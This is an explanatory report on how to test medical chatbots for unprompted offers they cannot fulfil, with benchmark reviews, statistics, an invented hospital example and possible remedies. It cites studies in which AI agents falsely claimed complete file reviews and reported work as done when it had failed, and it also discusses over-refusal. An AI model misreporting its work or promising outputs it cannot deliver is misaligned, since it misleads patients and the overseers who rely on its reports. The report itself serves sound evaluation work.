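| Plain-language summary | Nothing beyond text | Whether the summary is accurate |

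Tang and colleagues released the judged replies from all five models, and the detector has already marked which commitments are offers, so someone could start by re-examining those. However, under the detector's instructions, a commitment that depends on the user's next message usually requires no special ability, so its lists of required abilities are probably incomplete for offers and would have to be redone.

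The unchecked column is harder to deal with. The benchmark counts a promise as feasible if some sequence of actions could fulfil it, regardless of how often the chatbot would succeed. Even for reminders, the checker confirms only that the chatbot called the right kind of tool. If the patient asked for a reminder at 9 am and the chatbot set it for 9 pm, the promise would still count as anchored.

With diagrams, this could make a partial fix look complete. Suppose an operator connects a text-only chatbot to an image generator that gets every label right in 75% of diagrams. All the chatbot's offers of diagrams would now pass the check, but one in four patients who accepted would receive a mislabeled diagram.

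## How to test a chatbot for offers it cannot keep

A tester can check whether a chatbot keeps its offers by asking it ordinary health questions, accepting its offers and having clinicians grade the results. This takes more work than scoring answers, because each offer requires at least one more exchange and someone has to inspect the result. Several existing tests cover parts of this procedure, but none of the closest ones follows an offer through to delivery.

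### What existing tests measure

OpenAI's HealthBench is a widely used test of open-ended health answers. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 largely model-generated conversations. The chatbot writes the next reply in each conversation, and GPT-4.1 checks which criteria the reply meets. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A later version, HealthBench Professional, uses clinicians' own chats. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI started with 15,079 of these chats and kept 525.

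Both versions grade a single reply, so if it ends with "Would you like a labelled diagram?", the chatbot never has to produce one. A criterion might happen to reward or penalise the offer, but the test doesn't check whether the chatbot can fulfil it.

The criteria can also miss errors that their writers did not anticipate. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted clinical errors in otherwise unchanged answers without looking at the criteria, and the scores often stayed the same. In one illustration, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about as well as the safe original. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) had five model judges look for gaps in HealthBench Professional. In 89.1% of the conversations, a majority of the judges found that the criteria omitted something the prompt implied, although the judges often disagreed about which flaws were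 present.

The engagement-hook test in EUDAIMONIA examines how replies end, but it doesn't check for concrete offers to produce something. Huang and colleagues gave their judge eight patterns to find, including cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence and "I'm always here for you". They also filtered out information-seeking questions, which would remove most questions like the heart valve patient's. In a side experiment, a simulated user continued 270 of the conversations for three more exchanges, but the judge checked these only for further violations.

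Li and colleagues' refusal taxonomy comes closer because it separates offering an alternative from providing one. When 16 models refused harmful requests, 55% of the refusals included an offer to help with something else, and 39% included alternative help. The researchers did not accept any of the offers or rate the quality of the help.

The best check on whether a model delivers what it says it will comes from studying agents that review files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) gave 12 models jobs such as auditing the code of a billing service, then compared each agent's final report with a record of what it had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file. In 80.4% of those runs, it misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning that it had left files unopened. The researchers made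 the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour, so these rates do not apply to agents in general. The study also did not test offers, because the user requested every job.

| Test | Finds concrete offers | Accepts them | Grades what arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench and HealthBench Professional | Only if a criterion mentions one | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | No, only engagement hooks | No | No |
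| Li and colleagues | In refusals, mixed with vague offers | No | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Smyth and colleagues | No | No, the user requests the work | Yes |

A tester can still borrow from all of them, and the procedure below does.

### Listing what the deployment can do

The tester first lists the deployed chatbot's tools, such as an image generator, charting software, file uploads and memory, and the information it has about the patient. To do this, the tester has to choose a plan and settings, because a free account may lack tools that a paid one has. The default settings are usually best, since most patients will never change them.

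Testers can list the types of output a chatbot can produce by requesting a trivial example of each. If "Draw a circle and label it A" produces a picture, the deployment can make pictures, though perhaps not good ones. This is a better check than copying the list from the company's website or asking the chatbot, which are likely mistakes because either source may describe a different version. An error in the list shows up later, when the chatbot produces a type of output missing from the list or never produces a listed type.

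With this list, the tester can immediately identify some offers the chatbot cannot keep, using rules like those of Tang and colleagues. It is still worth accepting those offers to see how the chatbot responds, because one that admits it can't draw is much less of a problem than one that describes an imaginary diagram as if the patient could see it.

### Asking questions and recording answers

The questions should be ones patients really ask, and none should request a diagram, chart or calculation, because the test is for offers the chatbot makes unprompted. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example. The team took 91 questions from a Google collection of common searches and found 131 more with a search engine. The questions are short and vague, such as "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?"

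Some test conversations should have several turns, and some should include a patient's results, since an offer to make a chart is more plausible when there are numbers to plot. Testing software can mishandle longer conversations. In HealthBench Professional, 115 of the 525 cases include a second message that refines the question, but *MDIA* reports that the reference code passes on only the last message. A chatbot tested that way would respond to the refinement without seeing the original question.

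Testing with questions that tend to prompt offers is an efficient way to study how often offers fail, but it exaggerates how often patients receive offers. If the operator can share a sample of real conversations, the tester can compare how often the chatbot makes offers in those conversations and in the test. A large difference means the test questions are unrepresentative.

A prompt's wording can also affect the result. When Huang and colleagues reworded prompts slightly, the verdict on engagement hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons. Some of those verdicts would probably have changed anyway, because the models wrote a new reply each time. Asking each question in two or three wordings limits the effect of any one odd phrasing.

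The tester should type the questions into the product that patients use and save everything on the screen. Copying only the text loses pictures, buttons and clickable suggestions, so a saved answer may refer to a picture that isn't there. Draelos and colleagues collected their 888 answers by hand from public websites, with no added instructions. Partway through, Meta replaced the model behind its site, so 15 answers came from Llama 3.0 and 207 from Llama 3.1. Recording the date and any visible version number with each answer makes such changes easier to detect.

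The tester should ask each question in a new conversation. If the chatbot has memory, the tester should either turn it off or give every conversation the same fictional history. Otherwise, earlier questions and answers may affect later answers.

### Finding and sorting the offers

Next, the tester has to find every offer in the saved answers, by hand or with a model's help. This requires a written definition with examples, because similar definitions can produce very different counts. When Tang and colleagues compared their detector with an existing set of labels for offers and promises in everyday dialogue, agreement was barely better than chance (a chance-corrected score of 0.10), mainly because the older labels also covered accepting an offer and actions within the conversation.

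If a detector flags too much, its mistakes are easy to correct because someone will read each flagged offer before accepting it. Missed offers are harder to notice. Suppose the detector finds no offer in 320 of 400 answers. A person reads a random 80 of those 320 and finds two offers, so there are probably about eight in all 320. If the detector found 90 offers in the remaining answers, the true total is closer to 98.

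The tester then sorts the offers by the type of output they promise. Most offers may be for more text, which chatbots usually deliver, so a combined failure rate can hide frequent failures of other types. For example, if 38 of 90 offers of diagrams and analyses fail (42%), and 10 of 210 offers of text do (5%), the combined rate is 16%. If a type has only three or four offers, the sorting is too fine to support any conclusion.

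### Accepting each offer

When an answer contains one offer, the tester can reply "Yes, please." When it contains several, the tester should accept each in a separate copy of the conversation, using the chatbot's own words, such as "Yes, please make the labelled diagram."

The tester can easily help the chatbot too much when accepting an offer. Someone who knows how image generators fail might write, "Yes, and make sure the coronary arteries are in the right place," which a patient wouldn't write. Answering the same 20 offers with the short reply and then, in separate runs, with a more detailed one would show how much difference the extra words make.

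When a tester accepts an offer, the chatbot sometimes replies with a question, such as which kind of valve the patient has. The tester should therefore prepare a fact sheet for each fictional patient and give only the facts the chatbot requests, for up to perhaps three more messages. The sheet can also include blood results, for an offer such as "If you paste in your results, I can chart them."

An offer to chart "your blood results" is harder to grade when the chatbot has no results and asks for them only after the patient says yes. One reasonable rule is to supply the results, grade the chart as usual, and note that the offer implied access the chatbot didn't have. Choosing a rule before seeing any outcomes matters more than which rule is chosen.

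The tester should also open every file and picture, because a message that the work is done is weak evidence. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated success. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place. A chatbot could similarly report that a chart is ready when the file is empty.

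### Grading what arrives

Clinicians should grade the outputs against a standard that the tester has written before seeing any of them. For a labelled diagram of the new valve, it might have four parts:

- The valve sits between the left ventricle and the aorta.
- Every label points to the structure it names.
- The valve is the type this patient will receive.
- The diagram has no invented structure that could mislead him.

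Specific criteria work better than general ones. Farrow and colleagues tested detailed lists of criteria on pairs of answers, one correct and one with a subtle error. The two answers scored the same in 3.6% of pairs. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked particular facts, the figure rose to 39%. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) also reports that narrow, case-specific items gave more reproducible rankings than several broad ones, such as how clearly a doctor or an AI system explained things.

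Each grading criterion should cover one fault. Dixit and Hosseini took criteria that gave full credit for meeting "at least one of" several requirements, split each criterion into separate items, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Scores in the affected conversations fell by up to 15.9 points.

Even a good list will miss some errors. Draelos and colleagues criticize HealthBench for this, pointing out that there are essentially limitless ways to give bad medical advice. The grading form should therefore end with an open question, such as whether anything else in the output could mislead or harm the patient. If clinicians often answer yes when an output meets every listed criterion, the list needs more criteria.

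For charts and calculations, the tester can plant problems in the data and record the right answers in advance. One patient's glucose results might mix two units, and another's step count might include a day when his watch was on the charger. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files they gave to agents, and before the main runs they confirmed that a model looking at only the relevant files could find each one. Similarly, the tester can check that a clinician with a spreadsheet gets the recorded answer.

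The clinicians should not know which chatbot produced an output. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, the people who collected the answers did not grade any, each answer had a random identifier, and the order of the chatbots varied from question to question. When only one chatbot is under test, the tester can mix in diagrams that surgeons have checked and others with deliberately swapped labels, which also shows how many known faults the clinicians catch. The tester can check whether the blinding worked by asking the clinicians to guess where each output came from.

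### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester follows this procedure with a hospital's chatbot and collects 400 answers. They contain 90 offers of diagrams or analyses, and the tester accepts every offer.

| Offered output | Offers | Usable | Flawed | Never appeared | Honestly withdrawn | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled diagram | 40 | 24 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| Chart of the patient's results | 20 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 80% |
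| Calculation or comparison table | 30 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| All | 90 | 52 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 42% |

An output counts as usable if it meets the whole standard. An offer counts as honestly withdrawn if the patient accepts it and the chatbot then says it can't do the task. If the chatbot writes a description and calls it a diagram, the diagram counts as not produced.

In total, 38 of the 90 offers failed, or 42%. With only 90 offers, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range:

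(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed failure rate, *n* is the number of offers, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 33% to 53%. A simpler formula omits the terms in *z*², but it is unreliable when failures are rare. If none of 20 offers failed, it would give an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would be 0% to 16%.

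The 38 failures also amount to 9.5 per 100 answers. The tester needs both this figure and the 42%, because either can change while the other stays the same. If the chatbot made twice as many offers of the same quality, the failure rate would still be 42%, but patients could encounter 19 failures per 100 answers. If it instead added 90 easy offers that always succeeded, the failure rate would halve to 21%, but patients could still encounter 9.5 failures per 100 answers.

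The 42% is more useful to a patient deciding whether to trust an offer, and the 9.5 per 100 answers is more useful to an operator estimating how many people are affected. The 9.5 applies only if patients accept every offer. If they accept 40% of good and bad offers alike, about 3.8 answers in 100 will lead to a failure.

The eight withdrawals count as failures because the chatbot offered something it then didn't provide. They need their own column because they do less harm than flawed outputs. A patient who reads "Sorry, I can't see your results" has wasted a message, but a patient with a wrong chart may act on it. If the chatbot withdrew all 20 flawed outputs instead of delivering them, the failure rate would stay at 42%, and only the separate columns would show the improvement. If withdrawals counted as successes, a chatbot could get a perfect score by offering everything and then withdrawing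 every offer.

Smyth and colleagues separate honest admissions for a similar reason. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed more of the planted defects (76.8%) than agents that falsely claimed a complete review (58.2%), but users of the honest agents knew the review was incomplete.

The rows for each type are more useful than the total for deciding what to fix. For most of the failed charts, the chatbot either never produced the chart or withdrew the offer, which suggests that it lacks access to the results. Most of the failed diagrams arrived with errors, so access isn't the problem there. The test included only 20 offers of charts, so the interval for their failure rate is wide (58% to 92%), but even 58% is far too high for a hospital.

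### Repeating the test

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so an offer may appear in one run but not the next. The quality of the output it then produces also varies. A tester can repeat the question to see how often the offer appears, or accept the same offer several times to see how often the output is good. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of slides about the benchmark, reports that scores are averaged over eight samples per example.

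Repeating a question provides less information than asking a new one. Suppose the 400 answers come from 80 questions asked five times each, and the 90 offers come from 30 of those questions, three offers each. If the chatbot fails on one offer of a valve diagram, it will probably fail on the next. If outcomes for the same question have a correlation of 0.4, the 90 offers provide about as much information as 90 / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 50 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 30% to 56%.

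Tang and colleagues use resampling to check how much their result depends on which requests happened to be in their set. They draw 1,000 random samples of requests from the set, allowing repeats and keeping all the replies to a request together, and recalculate the result for each sample.

Showing that a chatbot can produce an output reliably takes more attempts than showing that it can't, and a single good diagram is very weak evidence of reliability. To be 95% confident that a chatbot's diagrams meet the standard at least 95% of the time, a tester would need 59 correct diagrams in a row, because a chatbot that was right exactly 95% of the time would produce such a run in fewer than 5% of tests (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

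### When graders disagree

Clinicians do not always agree about which outputs are usable. Farrow and colleagues had pairs of clinical reviewers judge whether a planted error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, and the paired reviewers agreed in only 69.2% of cases.

Suppose two clinicians grade the 72 outputs that arrived in the worked example. They both call the same 46 usable and the same 16 flawed, and they disagree about the other 10, so they agree 86% of the time. If each graded at random but called the same share usable, they would still agree 59% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement corrected for chance, is (0.86 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.66.

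Disagreements between the clinicians can affect the result as much as the small sample does. If an output counts as flawed only when both clinicians find a fault, 34 of the 90 offers fail (38%). If one clinician's objection is enough, 44 fail (49%). The second, stricter rule is easier to defend for medical outputs, but a third clinician can also settle the split cases. The tester should choose the rule before grading starts.

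Some disagreement may come from clinicians who would judge the same output differently a second time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) left 81.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts unexplained. How much of this was inconsistency is unknown, because no physician judged the same case twice. Giving each clinician a tenth of the outputs again a few weeks later would measure it with little extra work.

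### Correcting a model judge

When judging written answers, a model can agree with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared Gemma 4 31B, an open model, with physicians' verdicts on HealthBench criteria. The model scored 0.698 for agreement with the physicians, who scored 0.672 for agreement with one another. Judging a picture of a valve is a different task, and earlier evidence suggests that models score wrong diagrams too highly.

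If clinicians regrade a random sample of the outputs, the tester can correct for the judge's errors. Let *s* be the share of real failures that the judge catches and *c* the share of good outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is *r*, the judge will flag a share

*f* = *sr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*),

and rearranging gives

*r* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 45% of 1,000 outputs, catches 92% of the real failures and passes 80% of the good outputs. The corrected failure rate is (0.45 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.80 − 1), or about 35%. This result is sensitive to the share of good outputs the judge passes. If that share is really 75%, the corrected rate is 30%, and if it is 85%, the corrected rate is 39%. A few dozen regraded outputs are therefore not enough to estimate that share precisely.

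The tester should calculate *s* and *c* separately for diagrams, charts and calculations, because a judge's errors can differ between them. *MeditronFO* found that replacing HealthBench's usual judge with Gemma 4 31B raised one model's score by 6.9 points on the full test and by 11.6 points on its hard section, so no single adjustment would make the scores comparable. The choice of judge also affects the detection of closing lines. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 flagged engagement hooks in 79.3% of replies and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49.3%. Claude's verdicts agreed moderately well with people's (0.66 after correction for chance), while GPT-5.4's hardly did (0.18). Two people agreed at 0.90, so the task was clear enough to humans.

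Someone should also read the cases where the judge and the clinicians disagree, because the standard itself may be at fault. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used models to judge replies against an OpenAI rule about preventing imminent harm. The rule calls for generic advice and a disclaimer, so the judges marked down replies with CPR instructions that could have saved a life. Similarly, a rule that every diagram must have eight labels could fail a clear diagram with six.

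### Apps, APIs and new versions

Developers often test a model through its API, which lets other software send it messages directly. This is fast and cheap, but the API may lack the app's instructions, tools and memory, so both the offers and the outputs can differ from those in the app. In one example, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own.

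An API test can miss an offer that the app's instructions encourage, and it can count a diagram as missing when the app would have drawn it. The API is still useful for trying out questions and training the detector. Before relying on it for results, the tester should ask the app about 50 of the same questions and compare its offers and outputs with the API's.

The results also become outdated when the model, system prompt or tools change, and the company may not announce the change. The tester should rerun the full test after every known change and ask a small fixed set of questions every month to catch unannounced changes. The tester should also keep some questions private so that nobody can tune the chatbot to them, which is why Huang and colleagues withhold their multi-turn conversations.

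A small retest will detect only large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 42% to 30%, the tester would need about 250 accepted offers from each version. At 90 offers per 400 answers, that is about 1,100 answers per version. With a monthly check of 50 questions, the tester could notice that the image generator had stopped working, but not that diagrams had become slightly better.

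### Scoring well by offering nothing

A chatbot that never makes an offer has zero failures per 100 answers, and its failure rate per offer is undefined. A report that gave only failures would rank it first, so the tester should also count the usable outputs that come from offers.

| Version of the chatbot | Offers in 400 answers | Failed offers per 100 answers | Usable outputs per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
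| Original | 90 | 9.5 | 13 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective | 50 | 1 | 11.5 |

The selective version, also hypothetical, fails on four of its 50 offers. It avoids nearly all the failures and still provides nearly all the help, unlike the silent version, which provides none.

Counting usable outputs also has a weakness, because a chatbot could raise the count by offering accurate charts that nobody needs. A better measure is the *missed-help rate*. Before the test, clinicians mark the questions for which a particular extra output would help, such as a timetable for someone starting four new medicines. The tester then requests each of these outputs directly, several times, and keeps only the questions whose output the deployment produces reliably. The missed-help rate is the share of these questions for which the chatbot neither offers the output nor includes it in its answer.

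Suppose 120 of the 400 questions remain. The original chatbot offers or includes the useful output for 72 of them, so its missed-help rate is 40%. The silent version's rate is 100% if it also leaves these outputs out of its answers. If it includes the medicine timetable in its answer without offering it first, that question doesn't count as missed help, because the patient still gets the timetable.

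The direct requests also give the over-refusal rate. If a developer stops the offers by telling the model that it can't draw, the model might then refuse patients who ask for a drawing. The missed-help rate would not show this, because it covers only what the chatbot does before anyone asks.

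## Choosing a remedy and weighing its cost

An operator whose chatbot fails to deliver on too many of its offers can change how the chatbot words them, which ones it makes, or what it can deliver. Changing the wording usually takes the least work but is also the least effective. For a medical chatbot, the best remedy is probably to let it offer only kinds of output that have passed a test, because this doesn't rely on the model's assessment of its own abilities. However, this requires a lot of testing and withholds some help that patients would have liked. Nobody seems to have tried several remedies on the same chatbot and counted the failed offers, so operators have to choose based on related evidence and arithmetic.

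### Banning the phrases

In August 2025, users published what they claimed was GPT-5's system prompt in ChatGPT, first on GitHub and a day later on Reddit. According to *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (Çıtak, 2025), the published text included instructions not to use phrases such as "would you like me to", "if you want, I can" and "shall I". It also included the instruction "If the next step is obvious, do it," and another to ask any necessary clarifying question at the start of an answer, not at the end.

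OpenAI had not confirmed that the prompt was authentic. Some commenters doubted that others could reproduce it and suggested that it might be a decoy. Çıtak adds that OpenAI described GPT-5 as a system that routes messages, which fits poorly with a single fixed prompt. That objection is fairly weak, since each model behind the router could have its own prompt, but the prompt's authenticity remains unproven.

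If the ban was real, it did not stop the offers. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *I can't counter the "Would you like..." question at the end*, someone who wanted to feed ChatGPT's answers into other software complained that GPT-5 kept adding suggestions. GPT-4o had followed an instruction to stop, but GPT-5 changed the wording slightly and included the question anyway. Other users had more success with the instruction "Do not provide questions or suggestions in the response." One found that it failed inside a long paragraph of instructions but worked in a list. These are a few anecdotes, but if the layout of a prompt matters that much, an operator would have to retest the ban after every edit.

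On 16 March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The notes present this as an improvement in tone. They do not give a figure for the reduction or mention whether ChatGPT could fulfil the offers that remained.

Banning certain phrases can change a chatbot's tone without changing whether it can produce what it offers. The hospital chatbot in the worked example made 90 offers of diagrams and analyses in 400 answers and failed on 38 of them. If the ban leads it to write "A labelled diagram would make this clearer, just say yes" instead, all 38 failures remain. If it drops half of its offers regardless of type, it makes 45 and fails on 19. The failure rate is still 42%, because the banned phrases are unrelated to whether the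 chatbot can draw. Failures fall from 9.5 to about 4.8 per 100 answers, but usable outputs also fall, from 13 to 6.5.

A ban can also make progress harder to measure. A search for set phrases, like Tannenbaum's, would find almost nothing if the model learned to make the same offers in other words.

Banning teasers can still be worthwhile because a line such as "I can tell you these three things that…" holds back information that the chatbot could have put in the answer. Patients may find it annoying or manipulative even if the three things are correct.

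### Doing the work instead of offering it

OpenAI's advice to developers now goes further than banning offers. *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to prompting its newest models, warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For tasks that can proceed without supervision, the guide supplies prompts that tell the model to take the next step itself. The model should make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them, and not stop to "offer to do the work" unless it has no way to proceed. It should still stop before an irreversible action, or if the task changes significantly, something blocks it, or the user has a decision to make.

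A chatbot that produces the output without offering it first can't promise something it then fails to deliver. The patient is never led to expect a picture the chatbot can't draw, and when it can do the work, he doesn't have to spend a turn accepting an offer. This works well for a plain-language summary, which he can read at once and ignore if it doesn't help.

Diagrams are riskier. In the worked example, 52 of the 90 outputs were usable and 20 were delivered with flaws. Suppose patients would accept 40% of the offers, whether or not the output would be usable.

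| What the chatbot does | Usable outputs patients see, per 100 answers | Flawed outputs patients see, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Offers first | 5.2 | 2 |
| Produces everything unasked | 13 | 5 |

About 28% of the outputs patients receive are flawed whether or not the chatbot offers them first, but without an offer, two and a half times as many flawed outputs reach patients, some of whom would have declined. An offer at least gives the heart valve patient a moment to wonder whether a chatbot can draw a valve. Without it, the diagram simply appears beside three correct paragraphs.

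Calling an output "reversible" can also be misleading in medicine. A programmer can undo a bad edit to a file, but a patient may still believe a wrong diagram after the chatbot deletes it, or may already have skipped a dose because of a misleading chart.

OpenAI did not write the guide for health advice, and the guide's prompts refer to steps within the scope of the user's task. The man asked what the surgeon would do, and a picture of the valve is arguably a separate task, in which case the model should neither draw the diagram nor offer it. A hospital that copied the prompts without deciding which extras count as part of the task would leave that decision to the model. The hospital could reasonably let the chatbot add short text unasked but require it to ask before making pictures, charts or calculations.

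### Offering only what has passed a test

The operator can instead keep offers but limit them to a list of tested outputs. In an invented example, a hospital requires a success rate of at least 80% and tries each kind of output 50 times, on different patients and operations. Because an output can do well in 50 trials by chance, the hospital lists it only if the lower end of the Wilson interval, rather than the observed rate, is at least 80%.

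| Output | Successes in 50 trials | Wilson interval | May the chatbot offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language summary | 46 (92%) | 81–97% | Yes |
| Timetable for medicines | 42 (84%) | 71–92% | Not yet |
| Labelled diagram | 9 (18%) | 10–31% | No |

The summary narrowly passes, because the lower end of its interval is (0.92 + 0.038 − 0.084) / 1.077, or about 81%. With 45 successes, the lower end would have been about 79%. The diagram fails by a wide margin, because even the upper end of its interval is far below 80%.

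The timetable succeeded more than 80% of the time in the test, but its true success rate could easily be below 80%. If it kept succeeding 84% of the time, the hospital would need about 385 trials before the lower end of the confidence interval reached 80%. The hospital might do better to improve the timetable than to keep testing it.

The results apply only to the kinds of output in the test, and the hospital has to decide how broadly to define each kind. When radiologists judged GPT-5's imitation scans, every one they approved came from six of the 22 scenarios. Similarly, all nine good diagrams in the invented test might show the whole heart from the front. The hospital could then treat that view as a separate kind of output, but it would need new trials, because any set of 50 results will contain some group that did well by chance.

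The list also has to control what the chatbot writes. Putting it in the system prompt is easy, but Tang and colleagues found that written rules about abilities could make small models refuse tasks they could do. A user in the *I can't counter the "Would you like..." question at the end* thread suggested sending the last paragraph of each answer to a cheap, fast classifier and removing any suggestions it finds. A hospital could adapt this to remove only offers not on its list. The classifier would miss an offer in the middle of an answer unless it read the whole answer, which would cost slightly more.

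Developers with access to the model have other options, such as training it to assess its own abilities or rewarding it for what it delivers after the user accepts an offer. Either might let the model judge each offer separately, which a fixed list can't do. Most hospitals can't retrain the model they use, and even a developer would need trials like these to find out whether the training worked.

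### Who sets the threshold

The 80% in the example is a judgement about harm. With *V* again the value of a good output and *C* the cost of a bad one, an accepted offer helps the patient on average only when

*p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*).

A threshold of 80% therefore implies that the harm from a bad diagram is four times the benefit of a good one, and a threshold of 95% implies that it is 19 times the benefit.

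Clinicians can best estimate the harm, since they know which errors lead patients to miss a dose or arrive unprepared for surgery. Patients know better how much a picture would help them. The company that sells the chatbot should not decide alone, because it may benefit from attractive offers and bears little of the harm when one goes wrong.

The model's developer is unlikely to settle the matter for them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and developers direct their own applications within those boundaries. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave wrong medication doses as an example of a model understanding a task but making mistakes in carrying it out. It recommended reducing the impact by avoiding errors, expressing uncertainty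 and giving users the information they need to decide. That passage contains no acceptable error rate, and one rate could hardly suit both a hospital and a cookery site, so the hospital, or whoever supplies its chatbot, has to choose its own.

The hospital needs a separate, much stricter limit for dangerous errors. The four failed summaries might just have been too long, or one of them might have told a man with a mechanical valve to stop his blood thinner. Fifty trials are too few to show that the chatbot meets the stricter limit. Even if none of the 50 summaries contained a dangerous error, the upper end of the Wilson interval for the rate of such errors would be about 7%.

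For dose calculations, an accuracy threshold of 80% would allow up to one wrong dose in five. With a 95% threshold, even 50 correct answers out of 50 would not be enough, because the lower end of the confidence interval would be about 93%. The hospital would do better to have the chatbot pass the patient's details to dosing software that pharmacists have already checked, or refer the user to a pharmacist.

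### Stating limits and showing tools

An offer can state what it depends on, as in "If you paste in your results, I can chart them." In the worked example, this wording could have prevented some of the 13 failures in which no chart arrived, if the chatbot had charting software. It would not have helped with the three charts that arrived with mistakes.

A warning about mistakes needs to be based on a measured success rate or a known weakness. A patient can learn what to doubt and how to check it from "I sometimes put labels in the wrong place, so check this against your surgeon's leaflet", but not from "AI can make mistakes". Whether patients would act on the specific warning is an open question. Offering a diagram that is right 18% of the time isn't sensible, whatever warning comes with it.

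Users' dislike of warnings can also lead developers to remove them. In another update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, OpenAI reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", which it said directly reflected user feedback. A similar change could remove a useful warning about label errors unless someone tests whether the warning still appears.

The interface can show some limits more dependably than the model can. A line under the text box could state that this chat can read files but can't make pictures or see medical records. Software would generate the line from the deployment's settings, so the model could not get it wrong. Allan Brooks could have checked a display like this when he doubted ChatGPT's claim to have reported his conversation.

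The hospital could also replace written offers with buttons that appear only when the right tool and data are available. A "Chart my results" button would stay hidden until the chatbot had results to chart. This should prevent many impossible offers, although the model could still write one in its text, and patients may overlook the buttons. Buttons would not make the charts more accurate, and they might make the charts look more official.

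### Giving the patient something better

Most remedies reduce the number of bad offers, but improving what the chatbot can deliver turns some bad offers into good ones. In the worked example, charts failed mostly because the chatbot lacked access to results, so connecting it to the patient's record might help more than any change to its instructions. The hospital would have to protect the data and then test the charts, since some that the chatbot couldn't produce before would now contain errors.

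The diagrams mostly failed on quality, and a library of checked drawings may be a better remedy than a newer image generator. Surgeons could check, say, 20 drawings of common valves and operations once, and the chatbot could then offer "a diagram that our surgeons have checked" and retrieve it. A generator produces a new picture for every patient, and each one could contain a mistake.

Retrieval can still fail if the chatbot shows a tissue valve to a man who will receive a mechanical one. That error is easier to prevent, because the chatbot can ask which valve he is getting and the file can have a plain caption. Choosing from a fixed list is also safer than letting the model write its own links, which sometimes lead to irrelevant pages.

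A library can't cover unusual anatomy or a patient's own scan, so some questions need a clinician. Referral takes up clinic time, makes the patient wait, and is of little use to someone who can't easily get an appointment. When referring a patient, the chatbot can safely say "Your valve clinic can show you a model of the valve" if the clinic has one, but "I can ask the clinic to call you" overreaches unless the chatbot can pass on the request and somebody will act on it.

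### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's newest Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, supports unrequested help. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the model should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity the user might want. Offering a diagram is one way to do that.

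The offer should also be honest. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec. The October version makes honesty and transparency one of five core values, which Newsroom America summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another core value, care, includes doing work people can rely on. A chatbot that offered a chart it could not make, or a diagram it usually got wrong, would fall short of both values.

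The new guidance on memory and context is more specific. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. When a matter is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask. It also should not use information about the user "merely because it is available". A hospital chatbot would therefore need a better reason to offer a chart of a patient's blood results than having access to them.

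An operator's instruction to be helpful and proactive should not override honesty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may adjust its tone and style to the context, but that only an explicit instruction can override its default of truthfulness. "End each answer with a useful suggestion" is an instruction about style, not an instruction to suggest things the model can't do. The article also describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which would rule out rewarding offers just because they prolong a conversation.

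The hard cases concern quality. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is whether to offer a diagram that the chatbot gets right three times in four. Being honest about uncertainty could mean offering it with a warning, while doing reliable work could mean not offering it.

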